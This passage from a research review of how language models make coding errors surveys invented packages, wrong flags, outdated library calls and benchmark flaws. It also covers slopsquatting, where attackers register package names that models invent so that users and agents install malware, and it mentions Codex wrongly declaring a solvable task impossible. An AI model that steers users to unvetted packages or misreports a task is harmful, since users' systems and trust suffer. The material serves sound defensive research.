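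The classifications also differ in which mistakes they include. Liu and colleagues count a mistake as a hallucination only if it directly conflicts with something the model had been told or should have known. One of their tasks defines a number sequence in which the item at position 1 is 3. A program that sets it to 1 contains a hallucination, since the prompt gave the correct value. Another program follows the definition but also fails, because it tries to use a later item before calculating it. Liu and colleagues call this a reasoning error and leave it out.

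The choice of definition has a large effect on the numbers. Of the 3,120 programs, 1,962 (63%) failed their tests, and 899 of those contained no hallucination by this narrow definition. The hallucination rate across all programs was 36%. Tian and colleagues count both errors that stop a program and wrong results from programs that run as hallucinations, so nearly all of the failures would count under their definition. Another 71 programs passed every test but still contained a hallucination in the narrow sense, which could be as harmless as a line of code with no effect.

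The kinds of error also depend on the tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Large Language Models for Competitive Program Generation* (2025) classified failed solutions to programming contest problems, after only 5 of 80 submissions had been accepted. The classification needed six additional categories for specific types of algorithm, which would rarely apply to answers about web pages.

Tian and colleagues built their test set from tasks on which models often failed in a particular way. On the tasks for one kind of logic error, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had an error rate of 100%. Because the researchers chose the tasks this way, that figure gives very little indication of how often the model made mistakes in ordinary use.

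### Seven kinds of error

The table combines the published categories of error according to whether a reader could find the mistake by checking the answer against the question, the documentation or the installed software, because readers usually can't tell why the model made it. All the examples are in Python.

| Kind of error | Example | What goes wrong | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question | Asked to merge two lists by adding their elements, the model suggests `a + b` | `[1, 2]` and `[3, 4]` become `[1, 2, 3, 4]` instead of `[4, 6]` | Silent |
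| Wrong logic | `while i < 0 and i > 10:` | No number meets both conditions, so the loop never runs | Silent |
| Invented name | `np.linear_regression(X, y)` | The NumPy library has no such function | Loud |
| Real name misused | `requests.get(url, data={"q": "cats"})` | The search term goes into the body of the request, where many servers ignore it; `params` would put it in the address | Silent |
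| Outdated usage | `yaml.load(text)` | Older versions of the PyYAML library accept this, but version 6 requires a second argument | Loud once the old form stops working |
| Wrong environment | `torch.compile(model)` on a computer with PyTorch 1.13 | The function arrived in PyTorch 2.0 | Loud |
| False explanation | "`round(2.5)` returns 3" | Python 3 returns 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number | Silent |

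The first row covers most of what Kabir and colleagues called conceptual errors. Its example comes from Liu and colleagues, who point out that "merging two integer lists" could mean either operation. If the user wrote only that, the error is partly due to the question. Liu and colleagues blamed an unclear or incomplete request in only 1.9% of cases, but their tasks came from benchmarks, whose authors normally take care to be precise, and real users are probably vaguer.

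The same code can also be right for one request and wrong for another, so a grader needs to see the question to judge the answer. As an example of faulty logic, Gao and colleagues list code that returns x if x is positive and −x otherwise. That code correctly computes an absolute value, so it is an error only if the user wanted something else.

The Purdue audit includes false explanations, but Liu, Tian, Zhang and their respective colleagues graded only code, so their schemes have no category for them. Studies of generated code therefore miss a kind of error that matters a great deal to people who ask a chatbot how something works. If those people never run any code, no error message can alert them to the mistake.

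The last column of the table has exceptions. Invented names usually cause a visible error, but many programs ignore settings they don't recognise, so an invented line in a configuration file may have no effect. The programming language matters too. Python reports an undefined variable only when the program reaches the line that uses it, which may be months later if the line handles a rare case. A compiler for Rust or Java finds it before the program runs. Rust's compiler is especially strict. In the collection that Nogueira and colleagues analysed, 23,416 Rust programs failed to compile, compared with 6,996 Java programs for the same set of problems. Java's compiler accepts some mistakes that Rust's rejects, so the models didn't necessarily make three times as many mistakes in Rust.

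Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong output, because classifying them requires judging what each program was meant to do. That was sensible for a study of this size, but it means the largest collection of labelled errors contains only errors that cause a visible failure. A developer who used it to decide what to check would look for missing imports and overlook the errors in the first two rows of the table.

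An answer can contain several kinds of error at once. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model used `yaml.load` to read a configuration file where the original developers had used `yaml.safe_load`. In old versions of PyYAML, `yaml.load` can run commands hidden in the file, so the answer introduced a security risk that ordinary tests would not reveal. The generated code also read from a variable called `spec_content`, although the function's input was called `file_content`. As printed, it would probably crash before reading any file. A developer who fixed the variable name would have code that seemed to work but was still unsafe.

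More information from the user can change which kind of error occurs. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex, OpenAI's older coding model, by requesting a program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when the bonnet is open. Such a program reads and sets "signals", standard names for the state of each part of the car. Given a one-line request, all three models invented signals, and none produced a working program even after four rounds of feedback on its errors.

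The researchers then added a list of 20 real signals to the prompt. The models stopped inventing signals but confused two similar ones, using `Wiping.System.Mode` where the task needed `Wiping.Mode`, and again none of the programs worked. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o succeeded only when the prompt also included a partly written program, GPT-4.1 after one round of feedback and GPT-4o after two. Codex first chose the wrong signal and then produced code that left the wipers on with the bonnet open. After another failed attempt, it responded that the task was impossible with the signals provided, although the other two models had solved it with the same list.

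## Automated counts of invented packages, and attacks that use them

Grading answers by hand is slow, but a program can check in about a second whether a package name is in the registry, so researchers have counted invented packages in hundreds of thousands of answers. Flags and functions have no comparable central list, so counting invented ones takes more work.

### How the counts work

Researchers send a model many programming requests and save the replies. A script collects the package names from each reply, ideally from install commands such as `pip install pandas` for Python or `npm install express` for JavaScript. It then looks up each name in the registry and counts any name that isn't there as invented.

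Most replies contain no install command, so studies usually have to take package names from the code. The name in a Python import statement may differ from the package's name. For example, developers install the machine learning library `scikit-learn` under that name but write `import sklearn`. A script that treated import names as package names would count some correct programs as errors. A careful study first matches import names to packages and excludes those that belong to a real package from its count. It also excludes modules that come with the language, file paths, and other text that the script mistook for a package.

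Even then, the lookup only shows that somebody has registered the name. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to extract tables from PDF files and is told to run `pip install tabula`. That package exists, but it formats plain-text tables and was last released in November 2012. The user needed `tabula-py`. An automated count would treat the answer as correct, so these studies miss answers that name a real package but the wrong one.

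### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models, including three commercial models from OpenAI and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

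Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so the researchers got most of the package names by asking the models. They gave each code sample back to the model that generated it and asked which packages the code needed, and also asked which packages would help with the original request. Developers might well ask the same questions when their code stops because a package is missing. The researchers compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024.

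The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 35.71% in JavaScript. The overall rate of 19.7% is mostly a result of which models were tested, since 13 of the 16 were open.

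Few of the invented names were small misspellings of real ones. In Python, 13% were within two characters of a real package name, while nearly half differed from every real name by six characters or more. Only 133 names, or 0.17%, were packages that had since disappeared from PyPI, though Spracklen and colleagues had expected many. Confusion between languages was a more common source, as 8.7% of the invented Python packages were real JavaScript ones.

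The researchers also tested whether the same invented names recur. They took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the invented name appeared in all ten replies, in 39% it never appeared again, and in the remaining 18% it appeared in some of the replies. Because an invented name may appear every time, asking again is an unreliable way to check whether a package exists.

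The models mostly invented different names, even though several belonged to the same family. Of the distinct invented names, 81% were each produced by only one model.

### What the remedies achieved

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two small open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B. The first added suggestions of relevant real packages to the prompt. The second asked the model whether the packages it had named were valid and, if it answered no, made it try again, up to five times. The third, fine-tuning, trained the models further on earlier answers from which the researchers had removed the invented names.

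| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder: invented packages | CodeLlama: invented packages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Real packages in the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Model checks its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The self-check hardly helped CodeLlama because it tended to call any package valid. Fine-tuning worked best, but it made the models worse at solving programming problems. On a standard test, DeepSeek Coder solved 25.3% of the problems after fine-tuning, down from 51.4%, and CodeLlama fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the remedies as maintaining code quality. Few developers would accept a model that solves half as many problems in exchange for fewer invented packages. The other two remedies leave the model unchanged.

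### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov sent the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). For each model, the November 2026 version of the paper gives the share of package mentions that were invented and the share of answers that contained at least one invented package.

| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Python answers | JavaScript answers |
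|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

The rates per answer are lower because many answers didn't mention any package. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, made roughly 34,400 mentions in 39,964 answers. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those replies can't contain an invented package.

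In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote JavaScript code for collecting monitoring data. The code loaded `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, and on the next line `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. A reader could easily take the first for a shorter form of the second. An attacker couldn't register the invented name, because someone else already owns the `@opentelemetry` prefix.

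DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, did about as well as the commercial models. In 2024, the average rate of invented packages had been four times as high for open models as for commercial ones. But Churilov tested only one open model and notes that smaller ones may still have rates like those of 2024.

Churilov also concludes that the 2026 models are about level with the commercial models of 2024, but that comparison is less secure. Churilov's script took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. Churilov's benchmark for the best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, also covers only Python. Haiku 4.5 did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in Python (4.38% of mentions) but better in JavaScript (2.04%, compared with 4.00%). The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training,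 which would make their rates look better.

Two patterns from 2024 reversed. Every model now invents more packages for Python than for JavaScript, and prompts written by a language model now lead to more invented packages than Stack Overflow questions do. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are more varied and give a model more ways to combine real parts into a wrong name. The change in method may also have contributed. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, January 2025), which also took names from imports, had already found a lower rate for JavaScript. Averaged over 11 models, 14.7% of its JavaScript prompts led to an invented package, compared with 23.1% for Python.

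Krishna and colleagues suggest registry size as a possible cause. At the time, npm held about 3.4 million packages and PyPI about 600,000, so a name that a model makes up for JavaScript is more likely to already belong to a real package. If so, some of JavaScript's advantage comes from answers like `tabula`, where the package exists but is the wrong one.

### How Churilov's rates fell by a fifth

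Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1% of mentions. They relied on lists of package names from 2025, which lacked packages published between then and the test. For the November version, Churilov checked each live registry with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every check agreed. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a name that somebody registered after the answer still counts as invented.

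For Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Most of the drop, 189 mentions, came from recognizing import names of real packages, which the earlier versions had counted as errors. The live checks removed another 51 mentions of packages that had existed when the model named them. A further 44 were names that no registry would accept, and the remaining 12 were mostly cases that the checks couldn't settle. Some import names of real packages are probably still counted as invented, because Churilov's table of import names covers only about 1,157 common ones.

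### Names that all five models invent

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. This is compatible with the 2024 finding that most invented names appear in only one model's output, since a few names can be very common while many others are rare.

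Churilov suggests two explanations for why different companies' models invent the same package names. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which the models then learn from the same web pages. Models may also apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Just over half of the shared names differ from a registered package's name by a single character. Training that corrects one company's model would not correct the others.

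### What 2.75% means over fifty answers

Sonnet 4.6 invented a package in 2.75% of its answers. If answers were independent, the chance of at least one invented package in 50 answers would be 1 − 0.9725⁵⁰, or about 75%. The chance would be 93% at the model's Python rate of 5.11% and 26% at its JavaScript rate of 0.60%.

A real developer's answers are not independent, however, because many of the questions concern the same language and the same few libraries, and a model that invents a name once may repeat it every time. The average is still about 1.4 faulty answers in 50, but those answers are concentrated among fewer people. If about half of a group of developers asked only about Python and the others only about JavaScript, a little under 60% of them would get at least one invented package in 50 answers, at the same average rate.

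The number of invented names also depends on the prompts. Half of them came from package descriptions, so they describe the sort of program that needs a package. Someone who mostly asks about error messages or basic syntax would get fewer invented names.

### Rust code and Go commands

Two studies of other languages report much higher rates, but neither is directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues gave six models 2,794 tasks in Rust, where packages are called crates. Of the models' 48,494 references to crates, 22.2% named a crate that was not on the researchers' list of real ones. The rate ranged from 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 26.9% for Claude 4 Opus.

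Some of these may not be errors by the models. About 45% were parts of Rust's standard library, which comes with the language. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models treated these as outside packages. But a correct Rust program can import a standard module on one line and use its short name on the next, and the method as described has no step to exclude such cases. Five of the ten most frequent "crates" are names of real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, which could be left over from tab characters, written in code as `\t`. Zheng and colleagues expect the true rate to be slightly lower than 22%, but it could be much lower.

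Naming a crate in Rust code also doesn't download it. The developer or an agent has to list it in a separate file first. An invented crate is therefore more likely to cause a visible compile error than to install anything.

In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked small versions of Alibaba's Qwen model for shell commands that install Go packages. Developers install these packages by web address, often one on GitHub. For tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, 41% of the addresses from the smallest model led nowhere, as did 34% of those from a model 14 times as large.

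The researchers also tested compressed versions, which store a model's internal numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. The strongest compression raised the smallest model's rate to 96% but lowered the larger one's to 10%. The second result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that compression consistently makes the problem worse. The check for whether a package existed was also rough. It counted a package as real if its address responded, although Go can sometimes install a package from an address that doesn't, and it even accepted the placeholder text "your package name". All the models in this study are far smaller than those behind the popular chatbots, so the results mainly concern people who run a model on their own computer.

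### When somebody registers the name

Trying to install a package that doesn't exist fails with a visible error, as in an example from Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* where ChatGPT recommended a nonexistent Python package. If somebody had registered the name, the installer would have fetched whatever that person had uploaded. Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that AI models tend to invent, so that people who follow the model's advice install it. Installing a package can run code on the user's computer, so a malicious one can do damage before the user notices the mistake.

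Security researcher Bar Lanyado ran the best-known demonstration, which was harmless. Lanyado had already found that GPT-3.5 recommended at least one invented package for almost 30% of 457 questions. For the follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* (March 2024), Lanyado put more than 40,000 questions to four models, according to SecurityWeek. One recurring answer was `pip install huggingface-cli`. The `huggingface-cli` command exists, but it comes with a package called `huggingface_hub`. Lanyado uploaded an empty package as `huggingface-cli` to see who would install it.

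ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports that a dummy package uploaded by Lanyado received over 30,000 authentic downloads in three months. Lanyado had uploaded a second dummy package to help distinguish downloads by people from those by automated scanners, which download every new package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, but says their cause is unclear.

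That caution is justified because, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had put the wrong command in the installation instructions for one of its projects. People who followed those instructions would have downloaded the package without asking a chatbot. A human could also have made the original mistake, since the command really is called `huggingface-cli`. The test does show that many computers will install an unvetted package if its name looks right.

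In a more recent case, an invented name spread without anyone planting it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the npm name `react-codeshift` before an attacker could. The name blends those of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) traces it to agent instructions that an AI wrote and no human reviewed. Other developers copied the project containing these instructions, which spread the name to 237 repositories, and agents were still trying to install the package every day. Agents can get the name from these files without a model inventing it again. Aikido and Xygeni both sell security products, so they have an interest in publicising such cases.

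### How many invented names have become packages

Churilov's study has the best evidence on how often invented package names become real packages. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) had done so within roughly six months. One of these contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the other 22.

Defenders also register invented package names, so a registration alone doesn't prove an attack. Krishna and colleagues found a placeholder in Ruby's package registry. In its description, the creator scolds the reader for not checking ChatGPT's code and calls the placeholder "a benign security engineer's project".

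Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from 30 April to 7 November 2026, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names leads people to register them. About 1% of both the published and the unpublished names were registered, so there was no sign that it does. But the archive with the list had only 20 downloads, and the test could reliably detect only a rise to about 10%, so a widely read list might still have an effect.

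The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. The attackers didn't necessarily get these names from a model. They may have picked names that people were likely to type by mistake, and a model may have arrived at the same ones independently. npm now holds 13 of the 23 names with its own placeholders. The security company Socket, which reviewed Churilov's earlier list, judged that attackers can't use names held this way.

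Other reports describe larger numbers of malicious packages, but with a weaker link to AI. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours under plausible names. The packages delivered one program that steals data and another that gives the attacker remote access. The number of uploads doesn't show whether any model had suggested those names or how many people installed the packages. Xygeni describes a single malicious package with a clearer link to AI, since models give its name instead of the name of a real add-on for a popular code checker.

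### Demonstrated and possible harm

The demonstrated harm is therefore small compared with the attention slopsquatting gets. If 2.75% of answers contain an invented package and 1.1% of invented names get registered within six months, roughly one answer in 3,300 would point to a package that somebody has since created. This assumes that registered names appear in answers as often as unregistered ones. Only some of those packages would be malicious, and the user would still have to install one.

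The possible harm is much larger, because an attacker would choose names deliberately. The 104 shared names make up 42% of the invented mentions, and a single package under one of them could reach users of four companies' models. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which invented names for code repositories and add-ons also misled agents, in some cases into running an attacker's commands.

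The registries can limit this without any change to the models. PyPI refuses certain names and treats some spelling variants as the same name. Those rules already blocked most of the Python names on Churilov's earlier list, leaving 41 that an outsider could have registered. Socket identified 12 such names on npm. Blocking or reserving about 50 names would be a small job, although new models may tend to invent different ones.

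## Measurements of wrong commands, flags and library calls

A script can check a package name against a registry, but no registry lists flags. The same flag can also do different things in different subcommands of one program. For example, `git commit -a` includes every changed file that Git already tracks, while `git branch -a` adds remote branches to the list it prints. A flag can also work differently across operating systems. The command `sed -i 's/cat/dog/' pets.txt` replaces text in a file on Linux but fails on a Mac, where `sed` expects a suffix for a backup file after `-i`.

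Counting invented flags requires the manual for each program, in the version the user has. The count would still miss a command like `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'`, in which every flag is real but `-delete` runs before the name filter. Most studies instead test whether the whole command does what the user requested, so an invented flag is only one of many ways to fail.

### How benchmarks grade a command

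In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) describe three ways to grade a command: comparing its text with a reference answer, running it, or asking a language model to judge it. Running it is the most direct, but each test needs a computer set up with the right files and programs. When they ran GPT-4o's commands, the model passed 86% of general one-line tasks, 72% of system administration tasks, and 68% of tasks that used advanced features of Bash, the usual Linux command language. Each group had only 50 tasks, so the last two figures could easily differ by chance.

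Comparing text is a poor way to grade commands because different commands can do the same job. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for the disk usage of the current folder. Both `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` answer it, but they share no flags and print the size in different formats. The researchers assembled 300 requests, most of them taken from an older benchmark and corrected where necessary. They gave each request two correct commands and tested whether various grading methods recognized each pair as equivalent. A method that compares program names and flags recognized only 20% of the pairs.

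Their own method runs the two commands in identical copies of a Linux system, compares the changes to the files, and then has a language model compare the printed output in light of the request. With GPT-4 comparing the output, the method classified 95% of the test pairs correctly. Half of the pairs were equivalent, but the other half came from unrelated requests, which made them easy to tell apart. Near misses are harder. For example, `sort` and `sort -n` can print the same thing for a small test file, so a grader that runs both could accept the wrong one.

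GPT-4o had the highest score on this benchmark, 74%. Westenfelder and colleagues scored the models with a cheaper judge that recognized 83% of equivalent command pairs, so it probably marked some correct commands as wrong. If its error rates on the test pairs also applied to GPT-4o's commands, the true score would be about 89%. It would be lower if the judge also accepted commands that were nearly right but still wrong.

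When asked to remove empty folders, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct `find` command and then added `rm -f /dev/null`. The added command deleted `/dev/null`, where Linux programs send unwanted output, and this corrupted the test system.

### Errors in the answer keys

The older benchmark, InterCode, took its 224 pairs of requests and commands from a collection curated by people. Westenfelder and colleagues checked all of them and found 102 faulty entries and 11 duplicates. Some requests were impossible or too vague, and some test systems lacked a necessary file. In 67 entries, or 30%, the reference command didn't run or didn't do what the request asked, so a model that gave the right command could fail the test.

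Model-drafted answers had the same problem in a newer benchmark, *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026). The language model Qwen3-Max wrote requests and matching commands for programs in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing. Although the prompt included each program's documentation and an instruction not to invent flags, an initial manual inspection found invented or misspelled options in more than half of the commands, such as `--silent` where the program had `--silence`.

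Another model then checked the commands against the documentation, and the researchers ran those that passed in an isolated system. Some errors got through both checks. One request was to run Git with its working directory set to a certain folder. The right option is `-C`, but the reference answer used `--work-tree`, a real option with a different function. Another reference answer swapped the input and output files of `dos2unix`, which converts line endings. If the output file already existed, that command would overwrite the file the user wanted to convert.

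Human reviewers found these errors by checking requests that the strongest model had failed even with the documentation. This search is efficient, but it misses cases where the model made the same mistake as the answer key, because those count as correct.

### Specialist tools, with and without the manual

The final KaliBench test has 5,000 requests covering 1,642 programs. It compares each command with the reference without running either, and accepts long or short forms of flags in any order. Each request is supposed to have only one correct answer, but a working alternative would count as wrong, so the scores are better read as a rough lower limit on how many commands work.

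GPT-5.6 Sol matched the reference exactly on 61.7% of the requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, got 51.7% with GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 got 44.0%. Claude's score is low mostly because it answered only 3,675 of the requests, probably due to safety restrictions on cybersecurity. It matched the reference exactly on 59.9% of those. The best open model, GLM-5.2, got 41.3%.

Li and colleagues also tested the open models with extra help. The table shows averages over 24 configurations.

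| Help given with the request | Right program | Score for flags | Whole command exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 45.1% | 22.3% |
| Names of 20 programs, including the right one | 95.2% | 48.7% | 28.3% |
| Names and documentation of those programs | 94.6% | 87.8% | 73.1% |

Given a list of programs, the models nearly always picked the right one, but their flags hardly improved. Documentation did improve the flags, which suggests that the errors came mostly from missing information about the flags rather than from misinterpreted requests. It also offset differences in model size. With the documentation, Qwen3 8B got 80.9% of the commands exactly right, more than GLM-5.2, which is over ninety times as large and got 74.8%.

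Li and colleagues describe four recurring errors with flags. Models mixed up long and short forms, as in `--d` for `-d`. They put hyphens in front of plain arguments. They made up long forms for programs that have only short ones, and they confused singular and plural, as in `--symlink` for `--symlinks`. All four errors follow ordinary naming habits, as `cp --dry-run` does, so a person who half remembered the manual might well make them too.

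### What counts as an invalid command

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, recorded every command that an agent sent to specialist network tools in a test environment. GPT-4o wrote the commands. On average, 35.9% were invalid, ranging from 27.5% to 45.7% over six runs, even though the prompt included advice on how to use several of the tools.

That figure includes calls to programs that weren't installed, calls that lacked a required option, and calls with malformed values, so it is not a rate of invented flags. Some commands contained invented parameters, such as `--dev eth1` to select a network card. But one program failed in 32 of 34 calls because its input data had the wrong format, and none of those failures involved a wrong flag.

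The errors were concentrated in the less common tools. Of the agent's 244 calls to a network program with several layers of options, 40% had missing or invalid parameters. Of its 100 calls to `cat`, which prints a file, only 3 had such errors, while 18 failed for other reasons, such as a path that didn't exist.

Some malformed values were harder to notice than a bad flag. Certain tools take a list of computer names separated by spaces. If the agent used a comma, as in `host1,host2`, the tool treated the whole text as one name and reported a network error, which can mislead an agent because it doesn't mention the malformed value.

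In other cases, the output of a failed command showed the agent how to correct it. For example, the agent used `ldapsearch -h` to specify a server, but the installed version required `-H`. By luck, `-h` printed the help page, which had the information the agent needed. Older versions accepted `-h` for the server's name, so the flag was probably outdated rather than invented. The agent kept no memory of such corrections between tasks and had to work them out again each time.

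### Cloud functions that few people use

Library calls are somewhat easier to check than commands, because a library's documentation lists each function with its parameters. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, used such documentation to test calls to Amazon and Microsoft cloud services. Each of their 622 tasks was a short Python program that stopped just before a call, with a comment describing what the call should do.

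To grade an answer, the researchers created a dummy function with the same name and parameters as the real one. A call was valid if the dummy accepted it, which required the right name, all the mandatory arguments and no invented ones. The test didn't check whether the values made sense, so a valid call could still delete the wrong file.

They also counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and called functions common if they appeared more than 100 times and rare if they appeared 10 times or fewer. GPT-4o's calls were valid for 93.7% of the tasks with common functions but only 38.6% of those with rare ones. The smaller models had the same pattern, with StarCoder2-3B's rate falling from 84.4% to 11.6%. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, so the counts only approximate how often each function appears in it.

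Giving the model the documentation is the obvious remedy. Jain and colleagues built a search tool designed to return the right page only half the time. The table shows how the tool affected GPT-4o's share of valid calls.

| Documentation given to GPT-4o | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| One page for every task | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
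| One page only when the first attempt looked doubtful | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Supplying a page every time helped with rare functions but hurt common ones so much that the overall result got worse. The model could already write correct calls to the common functions, and a page about a different function led to wrong ones. In the third row, the model first wrote a call without a page. The system then fetched a page only if the function's name was not in the documentation or if the model had assigned a low probability to part of the name. It fetched one for 3% of the tasks with common functions and 51% of those with rare ones.

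Documentation was much more useful with a perfect search tool. StarCoder2-3B's valid calls rose from 41.8% to 86.8% when it received the right function's name and list of arguments. The name alone raised them only to 52.7%, and the name with a prose description to 53.2%. A developer is therefore more likely to get a correct call from a chatbot by pasting in the line of the manual that lists the parameters. For common functions, the search tool did harm unless it found the right page more than 80% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page.

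### A call that one release accepts and the next rejects

Library developers often deprecate a function before they remove it. A deprecated function still works, but the documentation advises people to use something else. *When LLMs Lag Behind*, a 2026 study, includes an example from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. SciPy used to offer some functions from NumPy, a more basic library, under its own name. A program could count how many scores fall into each of ten ranges like this:

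`counts, edges = scipy.histogram(scores, bins=10)`

The call `scipy.histogram(scores, bins=10)` was correct for years and kept working while the function was deprecated. SciPy then removed `histogram` from its main list of functions, so the call now fails with an error because `scipy` has no such attribute. Its replacement, `numpy.histogram(scores, bins=10)`, takes the same arguments and returns the same result. A model trained mostly on older code may still produce the SciPy version.

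The removal causes an obvious failure, but other changes between versions cause no error. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, collected documented changes of both kinds. In one change of the second kind, Python code that used to print `Priority.HIGH` prints `3` after an upgrade. In another, Python's `sum()` became more accurate. Adding 0.1 ten times used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0, so a program that compares the new total with one it stored before the upgrade will find that they differ.

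### How often models use the wrong version

*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) covered eight Python libraries and found calls to deprecated functions in the output of every model it tested. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites a rate of 37.4% for GPT-3.5. The code in the prompts influenced the results, so this rate does not apply to library calls in general. Many of the calls would still have worked at the time, since a deprecated function may remain in a library for years.

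Later benchmarks test whether models can write code that works with a particular version of a library. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 39.9% of the 116 Python problems in the first GitChameleon when it had ten attempts at each. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved 48% to 51% of the problems in its successor, *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025). *GitChameleon 2.0* didn't test human programmers, so it is unclear how hard its problems are for people.

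Benchmarks like these use tasks chosen to expose errors. VersionExec, a test described in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), runs each program with both old and new versions of its libraries and discards any task whose solution works with both. This is a sensible way to study version errors, but a low score doesn't measure how often a model's everyday code is out of date.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it tested functions that had changed alongside functions that hadn't. It covered 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the functions were added, changed or removed across those versions. The models had to choose the right function for a gap in real code, name a function from its description, and recall a function's parameters. They had no search tools and answered without reasoning first.

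GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on stable functions and 86.1% on changing ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model averaged 80.2% and 68.9%. The gap was widest for the newest releases. Some answers counted as wrong may have been usable, because the test accepted only the function the original developer had chosen.

Adding a description of the function to the prompt raised scores by 10 to 20 points, but also stating the library version did not raise them further. When three models repeated the PyTorch part with time to reason, their scores rose, but the gap between scores on stable and changing functions still widened at the same rate from one release to the next. A user who writes "I'm on NumPy 1.21" in a prompt may therefore get the same code as one who doesn't.

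LibEvoBench also separates invented names from outdated ones by looking up each answer in the library's history. When a model chose the wrong function, it was usually one that exists in the requested version or one that never existed in any version. Names from the wrong version were very rare. That doesn't show that the models adapted their answers to the requested version, because a model that always suggests `numpy.histogram` is right for both old and new versions of SciPy.

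Models mixed up versions more often with parameters. When they listed a function's parameters from memory, generally 6% to 14% were from a different version, and 7% to 42% were not in any version's list. Some of the unlisted parameters may still work, since certain functions accept undocumented parameters.

Models may still write wrong code when told about a library change. Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models a description of each of 270 recent library changes and asked for code that used the new form. On average, about 75% of the programs made some use of the update. Of those, 43% ran, rising to 66% when the models had the full documentation. These shares follow the paper's definition, but its abstract applies the 43% figure to all the programs. Some programs that ignored the update still called the old function. The models included GPT-4o mini and several small open ones, so the result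 may not hold for stronger models.

### No rate for everyday flags

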